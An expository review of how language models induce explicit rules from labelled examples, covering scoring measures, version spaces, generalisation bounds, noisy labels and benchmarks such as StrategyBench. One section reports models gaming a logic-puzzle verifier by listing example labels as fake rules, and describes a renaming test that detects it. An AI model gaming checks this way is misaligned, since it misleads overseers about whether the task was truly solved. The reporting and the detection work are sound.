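# How language models induce rules from labelled examples, and how well those rules generalise

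## What it means for a language model to induce a rule

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it can often pick up a task from the text it is continuing. If a prompt contains a few solved cases followed by an unsolved one, the model will usually try to complete the last case in the same way as the others. Researchers call this in-context learning. It became widely known through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper's few-shot prompts held as many solved cases as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's internal parameters did not change, so any learning from these cases happened while GPT-3 processed the prompt. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also sorts prompts into zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot by the number of solved cases they contain.

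Each solved case is a labelled example, an input paired with its correct output. The output, or label, can be a category (such as "positive" for a film review), a number or a whole sentence. A rule is an explicit statement, in words, logic or code, of how to get the output from the input. (Papers in this field also call it a strategy, hypothesis, instruction, concept or program.) Rule induction means producing such a statement from labelled examples. As in philosophy, "induction" here means drawing a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, so the rule can be false even if every example is correct. More than one conclusion may also fit everything observed, which *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) treats as a main characteristic of inductive problems.

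### Two ways to use the same examples

A model that has a set of examples in its prompt can simply answer the next case, or it can first write down a rule and answer from that. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StrategyBench*, a benchmark for the second ability, put the difference into three short formulas. Write D for the labelled examples, q for a new input (the query), a for the answer and s for a stated rule. Direct prediction is then

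a = h(D, q)

and rule-based prediction is

s = f(D), followed by a = g(q, s).

The proposer is the model that computes f. The executor computes g and can be the same model, a different one, or an ordinary program such as a Python interpreter. Because g does not take D as an input, the executor gets the rule but not the examples, so it cannot use anything the proposer found in the examples but left out of the rule.

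"Direct prediction" means only that the model did not have to state a rule for the task. The model may still represent something like a rule internally, and if it reasons at length before answering, it may write one out. A step-by-step solution to a single query does not count as a rule here, because it covers only that query.

The number lists in Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, make a good first example. Suppose that D holds two labelled examples:

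- [2, 7, 5] → 2
- [1, 4, 9, 3] → 1

One proposer might write "the first item" and another "the smallest item". Both rules reproduce both examples. They also both give 3 for the query [3, 6, 8], but for [6, 2, 9] the first-item rule gives 6 and the smallest-item rule gives 2. A third labelled example, [5, 3, 8, 9] → 5, eliminates the smallest-item rule, which would give 3. "The first item" still fits, as do many odder rules, such as "the first item, unless the list has more than ten items".

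With direct prediction, the same uncertainty exists but can't be seen, because the model returns only a number for [6, 2, 9]. An answer of 6 fits the first-item rule, but 6 is also the median of the list, and the answer doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

Because f, g and h are separate functions, an experimenter can test them separately. One way is to skip the proposer and give the executor the true rule. *MatheMagic* (2025) does this with altered versions of arithmetic, posing each problem either with examples only or with a stated rule. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered 71.4% correctly from the rule with no examples and 47.3% from 512 examples with no rule. The much stronger GPT-5 did slightly better from the examples (87.7%) than from the rule (83.7%), so a correct rule is not always more useful to a model than a long run of examples.

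### How to score the result

Three measures recur in this literature, and they can rank the same two systems differently.

One measure of rule induction is accuracy per item, the share of unseen test items answered correctly, averaged over tasks. Each task is one hidden rule with its own examples and test items. Another measure is task accuracy, the share of tasks on which the model answers every test item correctly. Qiu and colleagues report both but prefer task accuracy as an estimate of inductive ability, reasoning that a model that has the rule should solve a task's items consistently.

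The third measure, rule recovery, concerns the rule itself. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) count a rule s as recovered when s(x) = c(x) for every possible input x, where c is the true rule. They check every input where that is feasible and otherwise a fixed sample of up to 4,096. This definition rightly ignores how a rule is worded. In their survey, Chen, Ruan and colleagues give the example of the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, …, whose n-th term can be written as (−1)ⁿ or cos(nπ), which are the same rule for whole numbers n.

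An example with invented numbers shows how much the measures can differ. Two systems attempt four tasks, each with ten test items. System A predicts directly, and system B states a rule and applies it.

| Task | A: items right | B: items right | Is B's rule the true one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | yes |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | no |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | no |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | yes |
| Accuracy per item | 90% | 85% | |
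| Task accuracy | 0% | 75% | |
| Rule recovery | no rule stated | | 50% |

A does better than B on the first measure but has solved no tasks on the second. B's perfect scores on tasks 2 and 3 come from wrong rules that happen to give the right answers on the test items. In the same way, the wrong rule "the smallest item" would get a perfect score if every test list began with its smallest number. On task 4, the proposer found the right rule, but the executor applied it incorrectly.

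The reversal between the first two measures happens with real models too. Qiu and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on a set of list puzzles like the one above. With direct prediction, it got 65.1% of items right and completed 39.6% of tasks. When it instead wrote one rule per task, which a Python interpreter then applied, it got only 51.6% of items right but completed 42.4% of tasks. This makes sense because a fixed rule tends to be right or wrong across a whole task, whereas direct prediction treats each item separately and can make a few errors in each of many tasks. On MiniSCAN, a puzzle about translating invented commands into sequences of actions, direct prediction got 61.7% of items right but completed no tasks.

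Rule recovery is the strictest of the three and the hardest to measure, because nobody can test a rule about English sentences on every English sentence. A common substitute is to have another model grade the stated rule against the true one. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a test built on text games, uses Qwen3.5-27B to score each stated rule 0 if it is wrong, 1 if it is partly right and 2 if it is correct. Two people who graded 99 of the same stated rules agreed with the model about as closely as they agreed with each other. This suggests the grading is reliable, but a grade is still weaker evidence than a check over all inputs.

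The measures tend to correlate across models. In tests that combine images and text, *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) finds that models which state more accurate rules also give more correct answers. This correlation helps in choosing between models, but is much less useful for deciding whether the rule behind a particular set of correct answers is the right one.

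### From logic programs to instructions in English

Researchers in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and logical statements, were trying to have machines write rules long before language models existed. Ryszard Michalski's AQ algorithm induced rules from examples in 1969. In the early 1980s, Ehud Shapiro induced whole programs in the logic language Prolog. In 1991, Stephen Muggleton founded inductive logic programming, a field whose methods search for a set of logical rules that accounts for given examples.

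*Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) illustrates rule induction with a task close to the number lists. From three examples (machine → e, learning → g and algorithm → m), a system can induce a two-rule program that finds the last character of a word of any length. The first rule returns the first character if nothing follows it. The second removes the first character and finds the last character of what remains. But somebody has to supply the building blocks in logical form (here, operations for taking the first character, taking the remainder and testing for emptiness) and restrict the space of programs enough to make the search feasible.

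*Language Models as Inductive Reasoners* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) criticises logic-based systems for that dependence on hand-prepared input. Such systems could not take in raw text, were very sensitive to mislabelled examples, and treated "be able to" and "be capable of" as unrelated symbols. Yang and colleagues proposed keeping both the evidence and the rule in English. For instance, a language model given short descriptions of the Venus flytrap, pitcher plants and sundews should infer the rule that a carnivorous plant probably has a structure for trapping prey.

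In the same year, *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea to labelled examples in a prompt. It used 24 tasks, from extracting the first letter of a word to deciding which of two sentences describes the cause of the other. Each prompt described a friend who had been given an instruction, showed five labelled examples with the outputs the friend wrote, and ended with "the instruction was …" for the model to complete. The researchers ran 100 such prompts per task.

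Honovich and colleagues introduced execution accuracy to score the induced instructions. An executor model receives the instruction and a new input, with no examples, and the score is how often its output is correct. In the notation above, this is accuracy per item for g(q, f(D)), with a language model as g. The executor was always the largest InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Instructions written by that same model scored 43.6 on average, compared with 66.4 for instructions written by people. Those from the largest original GPT-3 scored 6.5, and those from every smaller model in either family scored below 10. Honovich and colleagues concluded that the ability to induce instructions appeared only in a model that was both large and tuned to follow instructions.

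Within months, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) improved on those numbers by having a model propose several instructions for each of the same 24 tasks and keeping the one that scored best. When InstructGPT followed the selected instructions, it did at least as well as with the human-written ones on all 24 tasks. The average over the middle half of the results was 0.810, compared with 0.749 for the human-written instructions. So a good part of the original gap came from accepting the model's first attempt.

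The individual instructions remain more informative than the averages because they show what execution accuracy does and does not capture. For plurals, InstructGPT's most common instruction was to add an "s" to each word. That rule is wrong, but the executor often didn't follow it literally, and for "life" it produced "lives". For antonyms, 60% of the induced instructions were "Reverse the input", and the executor spelled the words backwards, although the same model got 83% of the antonyms right when it predicted directly from five examples. On the passive-voice task, GPT-3 often responded with "The friend wrote the following output:", which is not an instruction, yet it prompted the executor to rephrase many sentences in the passive. As a result, GPT-3 outscored InstructGPT on that task. Execution accuracy measures a rule and an executor together, and a capable executor can produce correct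 outputs from a bad rule or misread one that a person might have understood.

### Why write the rule down

The usual reason for inducing a rule, even if direct prediction often works, is that people can read it. This mattered early on in drug design, where inductive logic programming produced statements about which chemical properties make one compound more active than another, in terms a chemist could examine and dispute. Content moderation has a similar need today. *CHAIRO* (2026) describes a system in which QwQ-32B compares a post with similar labelled cases and writes a moderation rule, which then informs the decision. A moderator who disagrees with the decision can at least dispute the stated rule.

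A rule that people can read is also one that they can test and repair. "The smallest item" fails on the third list, and anyone can find that out before applying it to a thousand more. Somebody who reads "add an s" will think of "city" and amend the rule by hand. Direct prediction offers no comparable place to intervene: one can change the examples or add more of them, and then see what happens. (Reading the rule explains only the answers that an executor derived from it, however. If the model answered directly and stated a rule when asked afterwards, the two may have little to do with each other.)

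A more practical advantage of an induced rule is that it can be reused. The proposer writes it once, and it can then be used for every later query and possibly by other models. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) induces one instruction per task from example questions without labels, and uses it as a standing prompt. Smaller models tend to be poor at writing such instructions, but it helps if the model first writes out a strategy for each example question. On a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3% with an instruction made this way, against 59.5% with one induced directly from the questions and 62.0% with only a short description of the task. In inductive logic programming, a system can also store an induced program and use it as a building block for harder ones.

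However, a model can lose information when it puts a rule into words. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) examines puzzles in which a model must work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated pairs. According to the paper, putting an insight into a sentence discards subtle details from the examples, and each round of rewriting discards more. When models revised their own rules in the ordinary way, they often did worse than when they answered the original problem directly.

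## When the examples settle which rule is right

A model can only find the right rule if the examples point to it, and the first two number lists above leave both "the first item" and "the smallest item" open. Machine learning has had a standard way of describing this since Tom Mitchell's work in the early 1980s. Let H be the set of all rules under consideration. The version space is the part of H that agrees with every labelled example in D:

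V(D) = {s in H : s(x) = y for every labelled example (x, y) in D}

A new example can shrink the version space V(D) but never enlarge it. A rule is identifiable once all the rules left in V(D) give the same output on every possible input.

Whether a rule is identifiable depends on H as much as on the examples. If H contains only "the first item" and "the smallest item", the third list, [5, 3, 8, 9] → 5, shows that the rule is "the first item". No finite number of examples can identify the rule if H contains every rule that English can express. For instance, "the first item, unless the list has more than ten items" fits the examples until they include a longer list, and then a version with a higher limit still fits. So anyone who claims that some examples determine a rule is assuming a restricted H, even if they haven't written it down.

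### How quickly the alternatives disappear

Liu and colleagues restricted H enough to count the survivors. Each input in their study lists seven or eight attributes, every one of them low, medium or high, and the label is HELP or HURT. A typical rule is "HELP if x1 is at least medium and x5 is at most medium". The researchers knew the true rule and enumerated every other rule of the same general form. After each example, they counted how many rivals still fitted. The median counts were:

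| Form of the true rule | After 5 examples | After 12 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three conditions, all required | 1,013 | 24 | 0 |
| Three conditions, any one enough | 82 | 2 | 0 |
| Three conditions, at least two required | 9,881 | 251 | 0 |
| Four conditions, at least three required | 41,537 | 660 | 4 |

Prompts commonly include five examples, and here dozens to tens of thousands of rules still fit that many. A model that states a wrong rule after seeing them may have made no mistake in reasoning.

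Some examples eliminate far more rival rules than others. If the rule requires all its conditions, a HELP example shows that every condition held at once, which removes any rival that would have rejected that input. A HURT example shows only that at least one condition failed. In this family, about 90% of the rivals were first eliminated by a HELP example. For rules where any one condition is enough, HURT examples eliminated nearly all the rivals. The number of examples needed to identify a rule also depends on which ones happen to be drawn, so it has no single value. When Liu and colleagues drew fresh sets of examples for the same rule, differences between sets accounted for 72–96% of the variation in that number.

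The examples often settle the answer to a particular query before they settle the rule, because the rules that still fit the examples can all give the same answer to that query while differing on others. In the same study, 82.4% of the test items had only one possible answer before the examples had narrowed the possible rules to one.

*SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) builds a test around this difference, using puzzles about invented languages. A language has eight features of vocabulary and grammar, with two options for each, so there are 256 possible languages. In one puzzle, a stated logical constraint cuts these to 128. Three dictionary entries (*pudo* means "red", *levu* means "see" and *reze* means "dog") then each halve the number, leaving 16. In all 16, *helu* means "fox", so a question about *helu* has a definite answer. But eight of them put the subject first and eight put the verb first,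 so no method can guarantee the right answer about word order from these clues, and the correct response is to abstain.

Every set of clues in *SILICA* comes with one question that the clues settle and one that they don't, so a model that always answers, or always abstains, makes the right decision half the time. Xu and Guan first tested eight models of up to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out their reasoning. Four of these, all from the Qwen2.5 family of 2024, followed the response format well enough to be judged. They answered the settled and unsettled questions at almost the same rate. The larger ones abstained more often, but not more selectively. A model with 235 billion parameters scored 67.1% when it could write out its reasoning, on a measure where always abstaining scores 50%, and did no better than chance when it couldn't. None of these models is near the frontier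 of late 2026, but the prompt spelled out the entire procedure, so the failures show that a model can have everything it needs to check for ambiguity and still not do it.

### What decides among the survivors

When several rules fit, the examples can't rank them. Bayes' theorem makes this precise. The probability of a rule s after seeing D is proportional to

p(s) × P(D | s)

where p(s) is the prior, meaning how plausible the rule was beforehand, and P(D | s) is the probability of the observed labels if the rule is true. For a rule that fixes every output, and with no mistakes in the labels, that second factor is 1 if the rule fits and 0 if it doesn't. All the survivors get the same factor of 1, so their ranking after the examples is the ranking they had before.

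A language model gets its prior expectations from training. It will probably favour "the first item" over "the first item, unless the list has more than ten items" simply because people write the shorter rule far more often. A user can also ask for the shortest rule that fits, but models do not reliably find it. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor? (2025)* tested models on invented worlds, where they had to supply hypotheses to explain a set of observations. Their hypotheses mostly explained all the observations, but often were not the simplest ones that did.

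Asking a model for several rules doesn't necessarily help either. *HypoSpace* (2025) measures how much of the version space a model covers when it proposes many hypotheses. In one real genetic dataset, more than 100 hypotheses fitted the observations, but the models kept proposing ones from a narrow part of the space. Ten proposals from one model are therefore a poor substitute for ten random draws from the version space, and agreement among them is weak evidence that the examples settle which rule is right.

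### How far to trust a rule that fits

A rule doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. Even if many rules fit the examples, they may all be nearly right. A classic result called the Occam bound gives conditions under which this is true. Schapire and Sinha (2019) prove the bound in a few lines in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes from Princeton.

Let H be a finite set of rules chosen before seeing the examples, and let the n examples be drawn independently from one source. A rule's error is the probability that it gets a new case from that source wrong. A rule is bad if its error is greater than ε.

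1. A bad rule gets any one example right with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore fits all n of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εn).
3. Set this equal to d, the risk one is willing to run, and solve for ε.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − d, every rule in H that fits all n examples has

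error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / n

Step 2 is necessary even though only one rule is used in the end. Schapire and Sinha explain that the rule was chosen because it fitted the examples, so its success on them is no longer a fair test. Schapire showed this in class by asking his students to write down 20 binary digits each, which he compared with a sequence he had produced by flipping a coin. The best student in a class of 95 got only two of the first ten digits wrong, then four of the next ten. A single guesser has about a 5% chance of making two mistakes or fewer in ten, so about five students in a class that size would be expected to do so by chance.

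Now take a version of the HELP and HURT task with seven attributes, where a rule lists the allowed levels for each attribute and requires all of them to hold. An attribute with three levels has seven non-empty sets of allowed levels (allowing all three means that the attribute doesn't matter). That makes 7⁷ = 823,543 rules, and ln(823,543) is about 13.6. With d = 0.05, ln(1/d) is about 3.0, so the bound is 16.6/n:

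| Examples | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.32 (no information) |
| 17 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 333 | 0.05 |

With five examples, the bound is above 1, the highest possible error rate, so it rules nothing out. With 100 examples, any rule that fits them is probably right at least 83% of the time.

The bound depends on the size of H only through its logarithm. Liu and colleagues allow four conditions per attribute instead of seven, which leaves 4⁷ = 16,384 rules of this kind. This makes H fifty times smaller but lowers the bound at 100 examples only from 0.17 to 0.13.

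The bound is also conservative, because it has to hold for any source of examples and assumes that no two bad rules fail on the same example. Liu and colleagues use a similar argument to calculate how many examples are enough to identify a rule completely. For the rule about x1 and x5 above, their formula gives 70 examples for 95% confidence, but in their data, rules of that family typically needed about 15.

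One practical way to get a small H is to test a fixed list of candidate rules on new examples. Suppose a model writes 50 candidates, which are then checked against 100 further examples that the model never saw. For those examples, H has only 50 members, however many rules the model could have written, and any candidate that fits all 100 has an error of at most 0.07, again with d = 0.05.

All of this assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. If every example is a list of three or four numbers and the new lists have thirty, the bound doesn't apply, however many examples the rule fits.

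### A language model as the prior

Counting rules treats them all as equally plausible, and for rules in English the count is enormous. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, describes a way round this. Before seeing the examples, give every rule a probability p(s), with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. Then let each rule use up its own share, d × p(s), of the total risk d. Steps 1 to 3 go through as before, and for a rule that fits all the examples the bound becomes

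error ≤ (ln(1/p(s)) + ln(1/d)) / n

With equal probabilities, p(s) = 1/|H|, and the bound is the same as before. With unequal ones, some rules get a better guarantee and others a worse one. If the prior gives a conjunction a probability of one in a thousand, its bound at 100 examples falls from 0.17 to 0.10. If the prior gives it one in a billion, the bound rises to 0.24. As McAllester stresses, the guarantee holds whether or not the prior describes the world well, although a bad prior makes it weak.

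A language model can serve as p(s) because it assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or parts of words). This usually favours shorter rules, since each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, tried this on image classification. Their classifier was CLIP, which matches images to text, and the "rule" was the set of short texts that described the classes. In most of the experiments, a greedy search built these texts token by token to minimise errors on the labelled images. The language model LLaMA-7B supplied the prior. Because no set of texts classified every labelled image correctly, the bounds below use McAllester's more general version, which adds the error on those images to a square-root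 term.

| Task | Error on the examples | Error on new images | Bound from counting | Bound from the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes, handwritten texts) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 images per class | 2.0% | 13.8% | over 100% | 63.4% |

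The prior roughly halves the bound on the first two tasks, and with few images the bound gives a guarantee only when the prior is used. Akinwande and colleagues also ran the search on images with randomly changed labels. Accuracy on the training images fell along with accuracy on the new images, so the texts were apparently too limited to memorise wrong labels.

The bounds are strictly valid only if CLIP never trained on the labelled images, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. They also cover the text and the model together, and, as Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge, they can't explain why CLIP responds so well to short texts. Likewise, a low bound for an induced rule in English would cover both the rule and its executor.

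Most people who induce rules have far fewer examples than the tens of thousands of images behind the first two rows of the table. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) reports that this kind of bound is generally uninformative below about 1,000 examples, though the last row of the table is an exception. To improve the bound, the paper describes the task to the language model before asking how probable a prompt is. In one experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash detected hate speech in online comments, and the researchers searched for the prompt with the lowest error bound. With no description, that prompt was "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?", with a bound of 88%. With one sentence saying that the prompt was for hate-speech detection, it was "Is this hate speech?", with a bound of 47%. The second prompt's actual error on new comments was 11%. A guarantee of 47%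 on a yes-or-no question is barely better than guessing, so a held-out test is still much more informative at this scale.

None of this proves that short rules are more likely to be true. The argument works for any prior fixed in advance, including one that favours long and peculiar rules. Short rules do well under it because there are few of them, so a prior can give each one a fairly high probability. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) examines whether results like these justify a preference for simplicity at all, which philosophers and computer scientists still dispute.

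### Fitting the examples without a rule

A list of the examples with their labels fits any set of examples perfectly but cannot label anything else. The Occam bound correctly provides no useful guarantee for it. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n items with two labels, so H must contain at least 2ⁿ such lists, and ln(2ⁿ)/n stays at about 0.69 however large n gets, because the list grows with the examples.

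A checker that tests only whether the output reproduces the given labels will also accept a list of the examples with their labels. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that models exploited this on SLR-Bench, a set of logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound, and the model must write a minimal logical rule. If train0 has a red car and goes east while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a reasonable rule is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Some models instead wrote the equivalent of "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound". The project page, AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, similarly contrasts "plants with purple leaves are toxic" with "plant_01 is toxic".

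Isomorphic Perturbation Testing detects this by checking the same output twice, first on the original puzzle and then on a copy in which every train and car has a new name (train0 becomes t1, car0 becomes c1) but colours, lengths and other properties stay the same. A rule about red cars works equally well on both, while a list of names fails on the copy because train0 no longer exists. An output that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The method needs no access to the model's reasoning, and it also catches lists written to look like general rules. GPT-5, for example, once wrote a rule that seemed to apply to any train T, but its condition was that T had car0_1 or another car from a list of specific cars.

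GPT-5 nano took shortcuts on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, and GPT-5 mini, at its highest reasoning effort, took them on 59. The full GPT-5 took them on only four of 1,000 puzzles, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never did. Shortcuts were rare on easy puzzles. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, with none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

Helff and colleagues blame reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. To test this, they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train puzzles, rewarding one with the ordinary check and the other with the check that uses new names. After about 250 steps, the first copy's reward kept rising while its score under new names levelled off. By step 500 the gap between them was about 3.5 points out of 10,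 while the second copy developed no gap.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to list labels when it is trained with a weak checker. It is weaker evidence about the commercial models, because Helff and colleagues had to presume how those models were trained. The kind of training they presumed also doesn't always lead to shortcuts. All three released Olmo models in the comparison had been trained this way, but two took no shortcuts. The third, which had more of this training, took 13.

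The renaming test also misses some rules that only list the examples. A model could describe each eastbound train by its properties ("it has a short red car and a long blue one, or it has three green ones, or …") instead of its name, and the rule would still hold after the trains were renamed. Detecting such a list requires testing the rule on new trains or limiting its length.

### When some of the labels are wrong

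So far, every label has been correct. A single wrong label eliminates the true rule. Suppose the true rule is "the first item", but somebody mislabels the third list as [5, 3, 8, 9] → 3. This rules out "the first item", while "the smallest item" fits all three examples. If the next example is correct, [6, 2, 9] → 6, it rules out "the smallest item" too, and if H contains only these two rules, the version space is empty. With rules in English, the version space is never empty, since one can always write "the first item, except for [5, 3, 8, 9]", but every rule that fits the wrong label is false.

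The way out is to stop requiring a perfect fit and prefer rules that miss few examples. McAllester's general bound covers this case:

error ≤ (share of examples missed) + √((ln(1/p(s)) + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

For the 823,543 conjunctions with equal probabilities and 100 examples, the square-root term alone is 0.29, while the whole bound is 0.17 when the fit is perfect. A rule that misses ten of the examples has an error bound of 0.39. This error includes disagreements with wrong labels among the new cases, so even the true rule has some. Tolerating mistakes therefore loosens the bound considerably, and it takes many more examples to make up for it.

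*Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models induce rules when some examples are wrong. Each task showed ten examples, up to three of them wrong, and the prompt warned that some might be. The model wrote its rule as a Python function, and the measure was task accuracy, with ten test items per task. There were 250 tasks on lists of numbers, 300 on ciphers and 300 on addition in base 7, 8 or 9.

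Accuracy on the list tasks fell as the number of wrong examples rose. GPT-4o solved 39.9% with clean examples, 36.9% with one wrong example and 26.1% with three. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 43.1% to 30.5%. Results on the ciphers were more erratic. On the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, one wrong example halved DeepSeek-V3's score, from 50.0% to 24.3%, while GPT-4o's rose from 68.3% to 75.3%.

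Averages like these can hide changes in which tasks a model solves. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved 65% of the 100 tasks on the Atbash cipher (A becomes Z, B becomes Y and so on) both with clean examples and with one wrong example. But with the wrong example, it failed 15 tasks it had solved with clean examples and solved 15 it had failed. Li and colleagues call the share of tasks with an unchanged outcome the consistency score, which was 70% here. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, so the score may not reflect only the effect of the wrong example.

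The mistakes also reflect the models' priors. GPT-4o tended to describe addition in base 7 or base 9 as "base-8", and models mistook Atbash for a Caesar shift, a much more familiar cipher. A wrong label makes this worse, because a model that allows for labelling errors can dismiss examples that contradict the rule its priors favour.

Li and colleagues propose a method called Sample-steered Rule Refinement. The model first writes one rule from each of several random subsets of the examples, and one from the full set. The method runs every rule on all the examples in a Python interpreter and keeps the most accurate one. It then shows the model some examples that this rule gets right and some that it gets wrong, and the model revises the rule. The revision replaces the old rule only if it fits more examples. The subsets matter because some of them may contain no wrong labels. If there are ten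 examples, a random subset of five has a one in two chance of containing no wrong labels when one example is mislabelled, and a one in twelve chance when three are.

With one wrong example in ten, the method raised GPT-4o's score on the list tasks to 57.2%, compared with 42.4% for the best alternative, a majority vote over several chains of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 reached 64.8%, compared with 56.0%. Most of the gain came before any revision, since picking the best of the initial rules gave GPT-4o 54.0% and DeepSeek-V3 62.8%. The method helped little when the model did not start with the right idea, and GPT-4o solved only 5% of the base-7 tasks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.4% on the same noisy list tasks without the method, although the noise lowered its score by 7.6 points, compared with 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3 with the method.

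## Which tasks have a rule that can be stated

Every task discussed so far has a rule, though too few examples or a wrong label can hide it. Many other tasks have no rule, or have one too vague to be useful.

Modular arithmetic clearly has one. Suppose each input gives two remainders and the output is a number:

- remainder 2 after dividing by 3, remainder 3 after dividing by 5 → 8
- remainder 1 after dividing by 4, remainder 2 after dividing by 7 → 9

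The output is the smallest number that leaves both remainders. A rule can also explain how to find it, by starting from the second remainder and adding the second divisor until the result leaves the right remainder for the first divisor. For a new input with remainder 4 after dividing by 5 and remainder 1 after dividing by 6, this gives 1, 7, 13 and finally 19, which is correct. The same steps work for every item, and following them or checking the answer takes only arithmetic.

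From idiom examples such as "kick the bucket" → "die" and "spill the beans" → "reveal a secret", a model could induce the rule "give the figurative meaning". The rule is true of every item, but an executor can only use it to interpret "bite the bullet" if it already knows the phrase. With moral judgements, people also disagree about the labels. A rule such as "lying is wrong" gives bad answers when the circumstances matter, and a rule that covers the circumstances soon becomes as long as the list of cases.

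How much outside knowledge a rule can assume depends on what executes it. A language model can follow the rule "Write the opposite of the word" because it has learned the vocabulary, but a Python interpreter cannot.

### Scoring tasks for suitability

Tan and colleagues turned considerations like these into a scoring scheme. StrategyBench takes its tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. The researchers first removed tasks that need a program to generate or mark them, tasks on subjective or sensitive matters such as ethics and bias, and items longer than 2,500 characters. The model Qwen3-32B then scored each remaining subtask from 0 to 2 on five dimensions:

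| Dimension | What earns a 2 | What earns a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective scoring | Exact answers or clear multiple choice | Open-ended or subjective answers |
| Stable format | Inputs and outputs keep one structure | The format varies too much to show a pattern |
| Inducible rule | A few examples yield definite steps | Answers rest on memory, intuition or cultural background |
| Usefulness of a stated rule | A clear rule would prevent many errors | A rule is unlikely to help |
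| Outside knowledge (counts against the task) | The task depends heavily on it | The examples and the rule are nearly enough |

The total is

suitability = objective scoring + stable format + inducible rule + usefulness − outside knowledge

To be selected, a subtask needed at least 7 points out of 8, with full marks for objective scoring and usefulness, so it could lose only one point, on format, the rule or outside knowledge. People then reviewed the selection and removed tasks that plainly didn't belong, such as those with images. This left 44 of the 108 tasks, 356 of the 581 subtasks and about 124,000 of the 1.6 million items. No score covers whether one rule fits every item, because Tan and colleagues' definition of a task already requires it.

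The filter seems to have been looser than this description suggests. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on StrategyBench, whose listed tasks include movie recommendation, sports understanding and sarcasm detection. Movie recommendation, for example, is hard without knowledge of films. The criteria are sensible, but a 32-billion-parameter model did most of the scoring, and at least a few of its scores look too high.

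The five scores also don't measure whether anyone can state the regularity. In an artificial-grammar task, people see sequences that follow a hidden grammar and then judge whether new sequences follow it. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), people generally do well at this, but do worse when they have to explain their reasoning. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which language models did worse when they reasoned before answering. Such a task can have objective answers, a stable format and one regularity behind every item, and still be better suited to direct prediction.

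### Results on six kinds of task

Tan and colleagues sorted the 44 tasks into six categories by clustering their text descriptions and then correcting the clusters by hand. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote a rule from three labelled examples, and the smaller Qwen3-4B applied it. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three attempts at each question.

| Category | Direct prediction | Rule only | Step-by-step reasoning only | Rule and step-by-step reasoning |
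|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical (calculating, counting) | 34.3 | 15.9 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Logic (constraints, consistency) | 11.2 | 38.6 | 43.1 | 55.3 |
| Language (paraphrase, entailment) | 4.4 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 36.1 |
| Spatial (positions, movement) | 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Procedural (carrying out given steps) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 26.0 |
| Induction (hidden mappings) | 0.6 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 40.9 |

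A rule on its own raised accuracy over direct prediction in five categories, most of all in logic, but cut accuracy on numerical tasks by more than half. The drop probably came from executing the rule, because the model had to output only its final answer. Knowing the method for a remainder problem doesn't help much if the model can't write down numbers such as 1, 7, 13, 19 as it works. When the model could write out its steps, adding the rule raised numerical accuracy from 57.3% to 69.6%.

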